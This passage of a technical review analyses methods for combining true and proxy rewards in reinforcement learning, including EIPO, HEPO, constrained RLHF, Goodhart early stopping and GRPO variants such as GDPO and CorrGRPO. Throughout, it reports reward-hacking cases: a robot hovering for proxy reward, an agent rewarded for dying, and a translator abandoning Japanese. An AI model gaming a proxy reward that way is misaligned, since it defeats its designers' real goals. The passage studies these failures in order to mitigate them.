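Training changes the policy to raise L and changes α to lower it. If the policy earns less true reward than its reference, the bracket is negative, so α grows until the policy catches up. If the policy earns more, α shrinks towards zero.

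Collecting the true-reward terms gives

L(π, α) = (1 + α) · J_true(π) + J_proxy(π) − α · J_true(π_ref)

The policy can't affect the last term. It therefore trains on an ordinary sum in which the true reward has weight 1 + α and the proxy has weight 1, which is the same as a blending weight of λ = 1 / (1 + α). The rule for changing α, with step size η, is

α ← max(0, α − η · [J_true(π) − J_true(π_ref)])

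Suppose the true return is the success rate, α starts at 0.5, and η is 1 to make the changes easy to see:

| Update | Policy succeeds | Reference succeeds | New α | Weight on true reward | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.59 |

In the first update the policy is 30 points behind, so α rises by 0.3. In the second it is 10 points ahead, so α falls by 0.1.

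The designer no longer has to choose λ, but the scale of the two rewards still matters. In the cup example, hovering earns the robot more than placing the cup unless λ is below 1/55, so α has to exceed 54. HEPO starts α at 0 and changes it by roughly 0.01 per update, so even with a perfect reference, the robot would spend about 5,400 updates learning to hover before α reached 54.

### What each reference guarantees

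In its ideal form, EIPO requires the policy to match the highest possible true return. Every policy that meets this constraint is optimal for the true reward, so the proxy only affects which of these policies is learned. But nobody knows the highest possible return, so Chen and colleagues replace it with the return of a second policy that is still learning. If that policy has never put a cup on the shelf, its true return is zero. A hovering robot then meets the constraint, so α does not rise.

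Lee and colleagues chose their reference policy with this weakness in mind. When the true reward is sparse, a policy trained on a sensible proxy usually earns more true reward than one trained on the true reward directly, so matching the proxy-trained policy is a harder test. The test is still easy if the proxy is bad. For example, a policy trained only to stay near the shelf also hovers and has a true return of zero.

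HEPO's constraint has another limitation, which takes two lines to prove. Let π_S be the best policy for the plain sum J_true + J_proxy, and let π_H be the best policy for the proxy alone. By definition,

J_true(π_S) + J_proxy(π_S) ≥ J_true(π_H) + J_proxy(π_H)

No policy earns more proxy return than π_H, so J_proxy(π_S) is at most J_proxy(π_H). Because π_S maximizes the plain sum of the true and proxy returns, J_true(π_S) must then be at least J_true(π_H), so π_S always meets HEPO's constraint. If training were perfect, HEPO would therefore learn the same policy as a fixed sum with λ = 1, including all of its bias.

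So any advantage HEPO has over a fixed sum must come from imperfect training, during which a policy can easily fall behind its reference. That advantage may still matter a great deal, since real training is always imperfect. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO isn't guaranteed to converge to the best policy.

### EIPO on 61 Atari games

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on Atari games, with the game score as the true reward and a novelty bonus as the proxy. The bonus came from random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large in unfamiliar situations.

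EIPO mainly updates one of its two policies while the other plays, and the policies swap roles when the objective stops improving. The reference policy therefore learns from experience that the bonus helped to collect, and it can become much better than an agent trained separately on the score. This relies on the two policies staying similar, because EIPO corrects for the difference between them with clipped probability ratios.

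An experiment in a small maze shows how α changes during training. The goal was at the top, and randomly placed dots along a bottom corridor provided constant novelty. Agents trained on the plain sum were drawn to the dots and did worse than agents without a bonus. With EIPO, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps. EIPO earned the highest true return of the three methods, averaged over five runs.

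On the Atari games, Chen and colleagues ran each method at least five times per game and measured how often a run of one method outscored a run of another. EIPO beat training on the score alone 65% of the time, while training on the plain sum of the score and the RND bonus did so 49% of the time. EIPO beat a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule 59% of the time. In most games α rose during training, but in some it fell. In Carnival, the score jumped near the end as α dropped and the bonus became more important again, which could not have happened under a schedule that only fades the bonus.

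The averages for individual games are more mixed:

| Game | Score only | Plain sum | Sum with normalised score | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 4,929 |
| Crazy Climber | 151,203 | 147,677 | 135,970 | 137,036 |

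Chen and colleagues' leading examples are Montezuma's Revenge, where the bonus is essential, and James Bond, where it is harmful. EIPO does well in both. But they built EIPO on a version of the sum that first rescales the game score by its running spread, and this rescaling alone recovers most of the score lost to the bonus in James Bond. The rescaled sum also does slightly better than EIPO in Montezuma's Revenge. Stronger evidence for the constraint comes from games like Star Gunner, and from EIPO beating the rescaled sum more often than not over all 61 games.

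EIPO had a lower average score than training on the score alone in at least twelve games, mostly by small margins. An exact solution would satisfy the constraint, which forbids this.

The proxy also always keeps some weight, because α stays finite. Chen and colleagues saw the effect when they replaced RND with a curiosity bonus based on errors in predicting what happens next. In the game Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, so the agent earned a large bonus for dying. EIPO reduced the damage. In the racing game Enduro, the bonus and the score conflicted so strongly that EIPO did poorly, which they attributed to its inability to switch the bonus off.

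### HEPO on 29 robot tasks

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, 20 of which involved two robot hands. The proxies were the benchmarks' own dense rewards, which specialists had tuned carefully. The true reward for manipulation tasks was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. For most of the walking and flying robots, the true reward was the distance or speed they achieved, so it was not sparse.

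In every round of HEPO, each of the two policies collects half of the episodes and learns from all of them using its own reward. To keep α steady, the implementation updates it with the median of the last eight estimates of the gap between the policies.

With five runs per task, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a run trained on the proxy alone, and the confidence interval was entirely above 50%. This probability reflects how often HEPO won, not by how much. Training on the true reward alone generally did worse than using the proxy. EIPO and HuRL did better than the true reward alone but no better than the proxy alone. The fixed sum with λ = 1 did slightly worse than the proxy alone.

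That last result couldn't happen with perfect training because, by the same proof, the best policy for the sum earns at least as much true reward as the best policy for the proxy. The runs must therefore have stopped well short of their best policies, which is when HEPO's constraint can help.

Lee and colleagues then asked twelve graduate students to write dense rewards for a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. Each student wrote a reward, trained a policy, watched videos of it and revised the reward. Half of the process used HEPO and half used PPO, with the students split into two groups, so that the rewards would not suit only one method. The researchers then trained policies with all twelve rewards. A normalised score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 1 to PPO with the specialists' reward.

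| Method | Normalised score | Chance of beating the proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |
| Proxy alone | 0.44 | 50% |
| HuRL | 0.00 | 33% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 22% |

Two of the students had the wrong sign on the distance term, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Others had weighted the terms badly. For nine of the twelve reward functions, HEPO did clearly better than training on the proxy alone.

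This result is encouraging for people who write rewards quickly, but it comes from a single task. HEPO also had access to the true reward, unlike the policies trained on the proxy alone. No baseline was trained on a fixed sum of the students' rewards and the true reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the constraint rather than from using the true reward at all.

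HEPO's performance still depended on the quality of the proxy. Across the twelve rewards, HEPO's scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the scores from training on the proxy alone.

Some smaller tests support HEPO's design. On three tasks, HEPO did well over a wide range of proxy weights, while the fixed sum was sensitive to the weight. Replacing HEPO's reference policy with one trained on the true reward made it notably worse, sometimes worse than training on the proxy alone. On Montezuma's Revenge, HEPO beat EIPO when both used the same novelty bonus.

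### Does an unchanged optimum matter?

Lee and colleagues argue from these results that designers should aim to improve on the policy that the proxy produces, rather than insist on a method that leaves the best policy unchanged. They are right that leaving the best policy unchanged doesn't guarantee improvement, but the potential they used makes their experiments a weak test of potential-based shaping.

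A good potential estimates the long-run reward that will follow from a state. Lee and colleagues instead used the dense reward of a single step, h, as the potential, so their shaping term was γh_{t+1} − h_t. Suppose a robot runs steadily and earns a dense reward of 2 per step, with γ = 0.99. The long-run value of this behaviour is 200, but the shaping term is 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02 per step. The robot therefore loses a little reward for running well and gains only when its dense reward rises.

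The problem is clearer in the code for Ant, a four-legged robot. Part of its dense reward is already the change in a potential from one step to the next, so the shaping baseline takes the difference twice. The dense reward also includes penalties for the robot's actions, so it isn't a function of the state alone and the 1999 theorem doesn't cover it.

HuRL was at a similar disadvantage, because its heuristic should also estimate long-term value and Lee and colleagues gave it the same one-step reward. The scores of 0.00 show that designers can't simply put an ordinary dense reward into either formula, but not how shaping would do with a sensible potential. In Müller and Kudenko's robot tests, learned potentials helped on tasks where adding the same potentials directly to the reward did harm.

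A fairer comparison would estimate the long-run value of the dense reward, use that value as the potential, and give every method the same training budget. HEPO might still perform best, and it has the practical advantage of working with whatever reward the designer has already written.

### A target just above current performance

Exploration bonuses still usually have a fixed weight that designers tune by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Zheng, Ma and Wang (2022), in *CIM*, avoided this without training a reference policy. Their method, Constrained Intrinsic Motivation, maximises the proxy subject to a minimum true return, and the minimum moves:

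maximise J_proxy(π), subject to J_true(π) ≥ c × (true return in the previous round), with c > 1

The proxy's weight in the training reward is 1 / max(μ, 1), where μ is the constraint's multiplier. Until the agent finds some true reward, the target is zero, so the constraint holds and the agent explores freely.

Suppose c = 1.1 and the agent succeeded 20% of the time in the last round, so the target is 22%. If the agent reaches 21%, μ rises, and if it reaches 25%, μ falls. When the agent stops improving, it misses the target in every round, so μ keeps growing and the proxy's weight approaches zero. The method therefore anneals the proxy's weight according to the agent's progress rather than on a fixed schedule. However, it responds the same way whether the agent has finished learning or is stuck, so a stuck agent will lose its exploration bonus when it most needs to explore.

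Zheng and colleagues ran experiments on five control tasks with sparse rewards, including one where a simulated ant scores only after running ten metres. PPO with the true reward alone failed on all of them. CIM learned every task, with an average success rate of about 80% in a four-room maze and 100% at swinging up a pendulum. Agents without the constraint did worse. Some of CIM's advantage over other bonuses came from prior knowledge, because its proxy rewarded variety only in relevant measurements, such as the ant's forward position and speed.

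### Limits on the proxy itself

All these methods need the policy's true return throughout training. A simulator can supply it for every episode, but a human judge can't. When a human provides the true scores, designers can instead constrain the proxy and use those rare scores only to decide where to set the limit.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried this with GPT-2, a small language model, on everyday dialogue. One proxy measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used the average of several other measures of text quality and variety. As training raised either proxy, this average rose and then fell. They called the turning point the *proxy point*.

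The proxy points depended on each other, because the two scores were correlated. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the results of several training runs and took its highest point as a joint pair of thresholds. They compared three ways of using them:

- A cap maximised both proxies but kept each below its threshold.
- A floor kept the model close to the original GPT-2 while requiring each proxy to reach its threshold.
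- An exact target also kept the model close to the original, but required each proxy to equal its threshold.

The exact target did best over five runs, and the floor did nearly as well. The plain cap did worse than both. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, since the cap's objective pushes the proxies up while its constraints push them down. With an exact target, the weight on a proxy can become negative, so the model loses reward for overshooting. The exact target also kept its performance better than a fixed sum did when they trained three times as long.

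The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low gave faster early progress but a lower final score, and setting them 10% too high let the model over-optimise the proxies. Finding good thresholds therefore requires true scores. In another test, a search procedure adjusted the thresholds within a single run, checking the true measure whenever the model reached them. This saved a lot of computation, but the range of workable thresholds was small, so the search probably started near a good pair.

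*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes the same approach as a baseline, using a learned reward model. It finds the proxy point by comparison with a "gold" model, a separate reward model used in place of human judgments.

Training with multipliers in general can also keep switching between policies instead of settling on one, as the earlier table of three deterministic policies illustrates. A earned a true return of 10 and a proxy return of 1, B earned 1 and 10, and C earned 5 and 5. Suppose a designer wants the most proxy return with a true return of at least 5. When the multiplier is below 1, B has the highest Lagrangian. B breaks the constraint, so the multiplier rises above 1, and then A has the highest Lagrangian. A exceeds the requirement, so the multiplier falls below 1 again and training returns to B. The true return averages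 5 over time, but if training stops while the policy is B, the final policy has a true return of 1.

Moskovitz and colleagues note a weakness in the standard guarantee, which covers the average of the policies seen in training but not the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with an update rule whose last policy provably converges. Its objectives and minimum levels both use reward models learned from human comparisons, and the proof does not account for errors in those models.

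A designer who knows how an agent might exploit its reward can constrain that behaviour. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* describes an agent that was penalised for covering dirt, or for ending an episode with dirt it had picked up but not delivered. The agent never received the true reward in training. The penalty's weight was fixed, so the method is in effect a weighted sum, and it doesn't protect against exploits the designer didn't list.

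### Stopping early, with a guarantee

Another way to limit the harm from a proxy is to stop training early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out how to choose the stopping point without measuring the true return during training. They first trained policies on faulty proxies in many small artificial environments, and in 19.3% of these experiments the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

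Their explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return grows as its point moves that way. Training on a proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction until it hits a face. The point then has to slide along the face, which can take it away from the true reward's direction.

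Suppose the designer knows that the true reward points at most θ away from the proxy. If training moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy, the true reward could be as much as φ + θ away from the movement. The true return can fall only if this total exceeds 90 degrees, so the rule is to stop when

cos φ < sin θ

With θ = 30°, the designer stops when φ passes 60°. At that point, each unit of change in behaviour raises the proxy reward less than half as much as it would if the policy could move straight along the proxy's direction.

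The rule prevented every such fall in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward might fall. The guarantee also depends on the designer's choice of θ. If the real angle is larger, the policy can do as badly as one trained with no limit. Expert judgements can help to estimate the angle, so the method still needs some true scores, but before training rather than throughout it.

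*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a similar idea without stopping training early. The designer has to supply the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under a reference policy, and the method trains the new policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward with that correlation. The paper shows that finding this worst case reduces to minimising a linear function over a sphere, which can be solved exactly.

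### How many true checks a constraint needs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises designers not to rely on a high reward-model score and to evaluate the finished system with separate human judgements. The number of judgements limits how small a loss they can detect. If a policy succeeds with probability p and the designers check n random episodes, the standard error of the measured success rate is

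√(p(1 − p) / n)

At a 50% success rate, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 checks and 1 point with 2,500, so cutting the error to a fifth takes 25 times as many checks.

A constraint such as HEPO's compares two policies, so both measurements contribute noise. With 100 checks of each policy, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, and a policy that is 5 points worse will look better about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the designers need about 1,570 checks of each policy.

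Frequent checking creates false alarms. Suppose the true success rate stays at 50% throughout training, and the designers plan 20 checks, each on a separate batch of 100 episodes. They will stop training if any check shows a success rate of 40% or less. Each check has only a 3% chance of triggering this rule, but the chance that at least one does is about 44%.

Noise affects a multiplier less than it affects a single stopping decision, because the multiplier adds up many small changes. If the policy changes slowly, 25 updates with 100 checks each carry about as much information as one update with 2,500 checks. When α is near zero, noise also tends to favour the true reward, because it can raise α but can't push it below zero.

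Rare successes are harder to handle. When the true success rate is 1%, the estimate from a batch of 100 checks has a standard error of 1 percentage point, as large as the rate itself. About 37% of such batches contain no successes.

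## GDPO and how normalisation changes the real weight of each reward

A multiplier, a schedule and a hand-picked λ all set the proxy reward's weight, but the proxy's share of the update also depends on how much its scores vary. A reward that gives every answer the same score has no effect on the advantages, however large its weight.

### Weight times spread

A rough measure of a reward's pull on the update is its weight multiplied by its standard deviation. If the true reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the policy succeeds with probability p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Suppose the dense proxy has a standard deviation of 0.5 throughout training:

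| Success rate | Spread of the true reward | Proxy's pull relative to the true reward, λ = 1 | The same, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 5 times | equal |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.7 times | one third |
| 50% | 0.50 | equal | one fifth |
| 90% | 0.30 | 1.7 times | one third |
| 99% | 0.10 | 5 times | equal |

If a designer picks λ = 0.2 to balance the rewards at the start of training, the proxy has much less influence by the middle. It then regains its influence as the policy learns to solve the task reliably, even though λ stays fixed.

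This arithmetic assumes that the two rewards are uncorrelated, that the proxy's spread stays the same, and that the policy can affect both rewards equally easily. The last assumption matters because a reward's spread only sets an upper limit on how strongly it can influence the policy. A coin toss has a standard deviation of 0.5, but rewarding it doesn't move the policy in any particular direction on average. For GRPO, the relevant spread is the one within each group of answers, which the overall success rate doesn't determine. A model with a 1% success rate might solve every problem 1% of the time, or it might solve 2% of the problems half the time and never solve the rest.

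*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this rule. When rewards are uncorrelated and groups are very large, the correlation between one reward and GRPO's advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. In the example, at a 1% success rate, this correlation is 0.20 for the true reward and 0.98 for the proxy. At a 50% success rate, both are 0.71.

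They also trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. With GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. A judge model preferred its translations to those of the untrained model only 36% of the time.

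### One success in eight, then none

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can change the weights far more than this. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the model writes eight answers to a problem, of which the proxy gives four a 1 and the other four a 0. One answer is correct, and the proxy gives it a 0.

- The correct answer scores 1, four wrong answers score 0.1, and three wrong answers score 0.
- The mean is 0.175 and the standard deviation is about 0.315.
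- The advantages are +2.62 for the correct answer, −0.24 for the wrong answers that the proxy favours, and −0.56 for the other wrong answers.

The proxy's mistake does little harm here, since the correct answer still gets by far the largest advantage. Now suppose all eight answers are wrong and the proxy again favours four of them. The totals are 0.1 and 0, and the mean and standard deviation are both 0.05. The favoured answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. With λ = 0.001, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.0005, but the advantages are still +1 and −1.

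At λ = 0.1, the gap between wrong answers with high and low proxy scores is 0.32 in the first group and 2 in the second. At λ = 0.001, the second group's gap is more than 600 times the first's. If the model solves each problem 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups contain no correct answer, so most of its updates come from the proxy alone.

The same thing happens when every answer is correct, or when a group has no true label. Confining the proxy to a narrow range of scores, as HERO does, doesn't prevent it, because the division stretches the range again. *EFRame* (2025) describes how a length reward can then encourage wrong answers for being short and discourage correct ones for being long. It uses plain right-or-wrong rewards where possible.

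Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The weight λ therefore cancels only when λ times the proxy's standard deviation is much larger than that constant. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) shows this for a method that rewards agreement between sampled answers. With a typical constant of 0.000001, λ would have to be extremely small for the constant to matter.

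*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in language-model agents. The added shaping reward had a bounded total over each episode, but the program normalised over individual steps, where advantages could become much larger. Varying the coefficient over a tenfold range had no clear effect on the amplified advantages, which were between 7 and 9. The agents collapsed at every setting and finished at 0% or 1%.

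### GDPO normalises each reward separately

Many PPO implementations have long divided rewards by a running estimate of their spread, as EIPO did with the game score. The estimate changes slowly, so a small proxy reward can't suddenly be scaled up to full size because every attempt in one group failed. Dividing by this estimate changes the balance between two rewards only if the implementation rescales them separately.

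Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed at NVIDIA, applies separate rescaling within each GRPO group. It takes three steps:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each normalised reward by its weight and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of the whole batch and divide by the batch's standard deviation.

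MO-GRPO already normalised each reward within its group and added the results. GDPO adds the batch step, without which training occasionally failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with two answers and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using n − 1 in the standard deviation). If the better answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but GRPO gives the same advantages. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, before the batch step, so an answer that is better on both rewards gets a stronger update.

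Another of their examples doesn't work. Suppose three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The totals are equal, so GRPO gives every answer zero advantage. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but the second reward is one minus the first, so the normalised scores cancel and GDPO also gives zero.

In the group of eight failures, the proxy reward produces advantages of ±0.1 under GDPO with λ = 0.1, before batch normalisation, compared with ±1 under GRPO. The advantages are smaller because GDPO applies the weight after dividing by the group's standard deviation. Batch normalisation then partly reverses this reduction. If the model solves each problem 1% of the time, the batch's standard deviation is about 0.30, and dividing by it raises the advantages to about ±0.34. If the whole batch contains no success, they return to ±1.

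GDPO doesn't give the two rewards equal influence across a batch either, even when their weights are equal. It gives the proxy a spread of 1 in every group where the proxy varies, but the true reward gets that spread only in the 8% of groups that contain a success. Over the whole batch, the true reward's spread is about 0.28, so the proxy still has about 3.6 times as much influence.

### Tool calls, mathematics and code

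In the first GDPO experiment, small Qwen models learned to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another gave 1 for the right output format. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
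| 1.5 billion, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The model never learned the format when the standard deviation was left out, even though leaving it out seems an obvious way to avoid amplifying proxies. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible explanation follows from the arithmetic above. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO scales the small format reward up to full size. That is harmful if the small reward is a bad proxy, but it may have been useful here because the designers wanted the format.

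For mathematics, they trained three models with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. On the 2024 AIME, with 16 answers per problem:

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Answers over the limit: before, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
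| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both counts, but all six trained models were less accurate on AIME than before training. On the 1.5B model, both methods earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered better with GDPO, while with GRPO it declined again after about 400 steps. Without a run on the correctness reward alone, we can't say exactly how much the length reward reduced accuracy.

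In the coding test, a 7B model was trained with two rewards, one for the fraction of tests passed and one for length. GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had almost the same pass rates, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and broke the length limit less often.

These gains are useful, but in all three tests the designers wanted both rewards for their own sake. The results show that GDPO balances several goals better than GRPO, without showing that it protects a true reward from a faulty proxy.

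### Paying the easy reward only for correct answers

The usual way to stop a model from neglecting a difficult goal is to lower the weight on the easy one. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 7B model by lowering the weight of the length reward. They also tried a conditioned reward, which gave credit for a short answer only if it was correct. The table gives accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of answers over the length limit.

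| Length reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Weight 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% |
| Weight 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% |
| Weight 1, correct answers only | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| Weight 0.25, correct answers only | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Halving the weight hardly changed how strictly the models kept to the limit. Even at a quarter of the original weight, fewer than 5% of answers were too long, compared with 86% before training. Lower weights improved accuracy slightly, but only the models with the conditioned reward beat the original 55.4%.

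The condition works because it removes the length reward from groups where every answer is wrong. All eight answers then score zero, so normalisation has no small differences to enlarge. The condition also prevents a short wrong answer from outscoring a long correct one.

The models with the conditioned reward also wrote more long answers, and the extra room to reason could explain their accuracy gain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so three percentage points is about one problem. Across five mathematics benchmarks, conditioning the reward raised GDPO's average accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4% at full weight, while GRPO's stayed at 68.3%.

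*GDEPO* (2026) points out that mixing rewards can give correct answers a negative advantage. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct and six of those are short. With the conditioned reward at full weight, the six short correct answers each total 2, the long correct answer totals 1 and the wrong answer totals 0. The mean is 1.625, so under GRPO the long correct answer gets an advantage of about −0.9. If the problem needs a long solution, training makes that solution less likely.

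The condition also removes the proxy reward on wrong answers, where a learner may need it most. LaGEA did the reverse, giving guidance only on failures. A conditioned reward suits a proxy that refines correct answers, such as length, but it can't help a model that never gets an answer right.

Designers can also make a reward conditional on something other than correctness. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple, 2026) applied GDPO to image captions, with continuous rewards for correct details, coverage and language quality. It gave the language reward only when the caption's length, relative to a reference caption, fell within a set range. This discouraged very long and very short captions without pulling every caption towards the same length.

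### When normalisation amplifies noise

Normalising each reward separately scales it to the same spread, even when its remaining variation is only noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with an example of four answers, adapted here. One answer is clearly better on a reward that the model is still learning, so GDPO gives it +1.73 and the others −0.58. The model already does nearly as well as it can on a second reward, where the scores differ only by noise. The good answer scores 0.05 below average on it and another scores 0.05 above, which GDPO turns into −1.41 and +1.41. The normalised scores add up to 0.32 for the good answer and 0.84 for the other, so noise has reversed their order.

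With GRPO, a difference of 0.05 would hardly matter next to a large true difference. But when the noisy reward has the wider spread, it can dominate under GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues tested this with a simple choice among 50 options, using three rewards that had nearly the same average for each option but very different amounts of noise. GRPO mostly followed the noisiest reward, while separate normalisation gave the more precise ones enough weight to be useful. The safer method therefore depends on whether the noisy reward has the wider or narrower spread.

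According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards makes the minimum noise in the group's update inversely proportional to the variance of those rewards. Halving the standard deviation therefore quadruples this minimum, other things being equal.

The remedy that He and colleagues propose, stage-aware weighting (SAW), gives each reward a weight in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean over the batch. Unlike a planned schedule, SAW recalculates the weights from the current batch at every step. Take the true reward and the proxy from the first table, and let the proxy's mean be 0.5. With SAW applied to GRPO's rewards:

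| Success rate | Weight on the true reward | Weight on the proxy | Stronger pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.09 | true reward, 2 times |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | equal |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.91 | proxy, 50 times |

The first row is what a designer with a rare true reward would want. The last row should worry anyone using a biased proxy, because SAW shifts weight to whichever reward the model hasn't mastered. This makes sense if both rewards are real goals, as in the experiments by He and colleagues, but if one is a faulty proxy, SAW raises its weight just when the policy has learned the task. If a batch contains no successes, the true reward has no variation and the proxy gets all the weight.

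SAW improved tool-calling accuracy by small amounts:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 32.6% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 36.3% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 36.6% |

GDPO alone did slightly worse than GRPO on the larger model, so its advantage on this kind of task isn't fully reliable. On a summarisation task, SAW raised the total score from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. SAW added less than 3% to training time. He et al. acknowledge that adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient of variation, so the weights depend partly on where the designer puts zero.

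Correlated rewards cause a related problem, because when two rewards measure much the same thing, that thing counts twice. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) removes the correlation after normalising the rewards. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) later tested a similar method on tool calling and found little benefit. With three or four rewards, the method earned more training reward than GDPO but was no more accurate on new examples, and with two rewards GDPO was better. When two rewards are nearly identical, removing their correlation can even cause training to lower one of them.

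### CorrGRPO changes only the denominator

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's weighted total and changes only the denominator, which becomes the square root of the sum of all the correlations between the rewards, including each varying reward's correlation of 1 with itself. The denominator is √2 for two uncorrelated rewards, whatever their scales, and 1 if only one reward varies.

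That last property solves the problem of the eight failures. The table shows the results of applying four methods to the earlier groups with λ = 0.1, without GDPO's batch step. The last two columns give the gap in advantage between wrong answers that the proxy favours and those it doesn't.

| Method | Advantage of the lone correct answer | Gap, one success | Gap, no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.62 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
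| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GDPO | 2.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With CorrGRPO, a small weight stays small in both groups, but a rare success no longer gets an especially large advantage. CorrGRPO multiplies all of a group's GRPO advantages by the same number, so the direction of the group's update doesn't change. If a proxy with a wide spread outweighs the true reward within a group under GRPO, it still does under CorrGRPO.

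The main test trained coding models on seven rewards, ranging from valid syntax to passing every test. These are average pass rates on four benchmarks:

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO came first at every model size, while GDPO clearly beat GRPO only at the largest. Using CorrGRPO's denominator in GDPO's batch step didn't improve the 7B average.

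A simpler remedy did nearly as well. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops groups whose scores don't differ. Hu and colleagues applied this filter to the accuracy reward alone, so a group with no variation in accuracy produced no update, however much the other rewards varied. The 7B model averaged 50.7%, though DAPO's other changes may account for some of this result. At a 1% success rate, the filter would discard 92% of the groups, along with any help the proxy could give in them.

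### A separate policy for each reward

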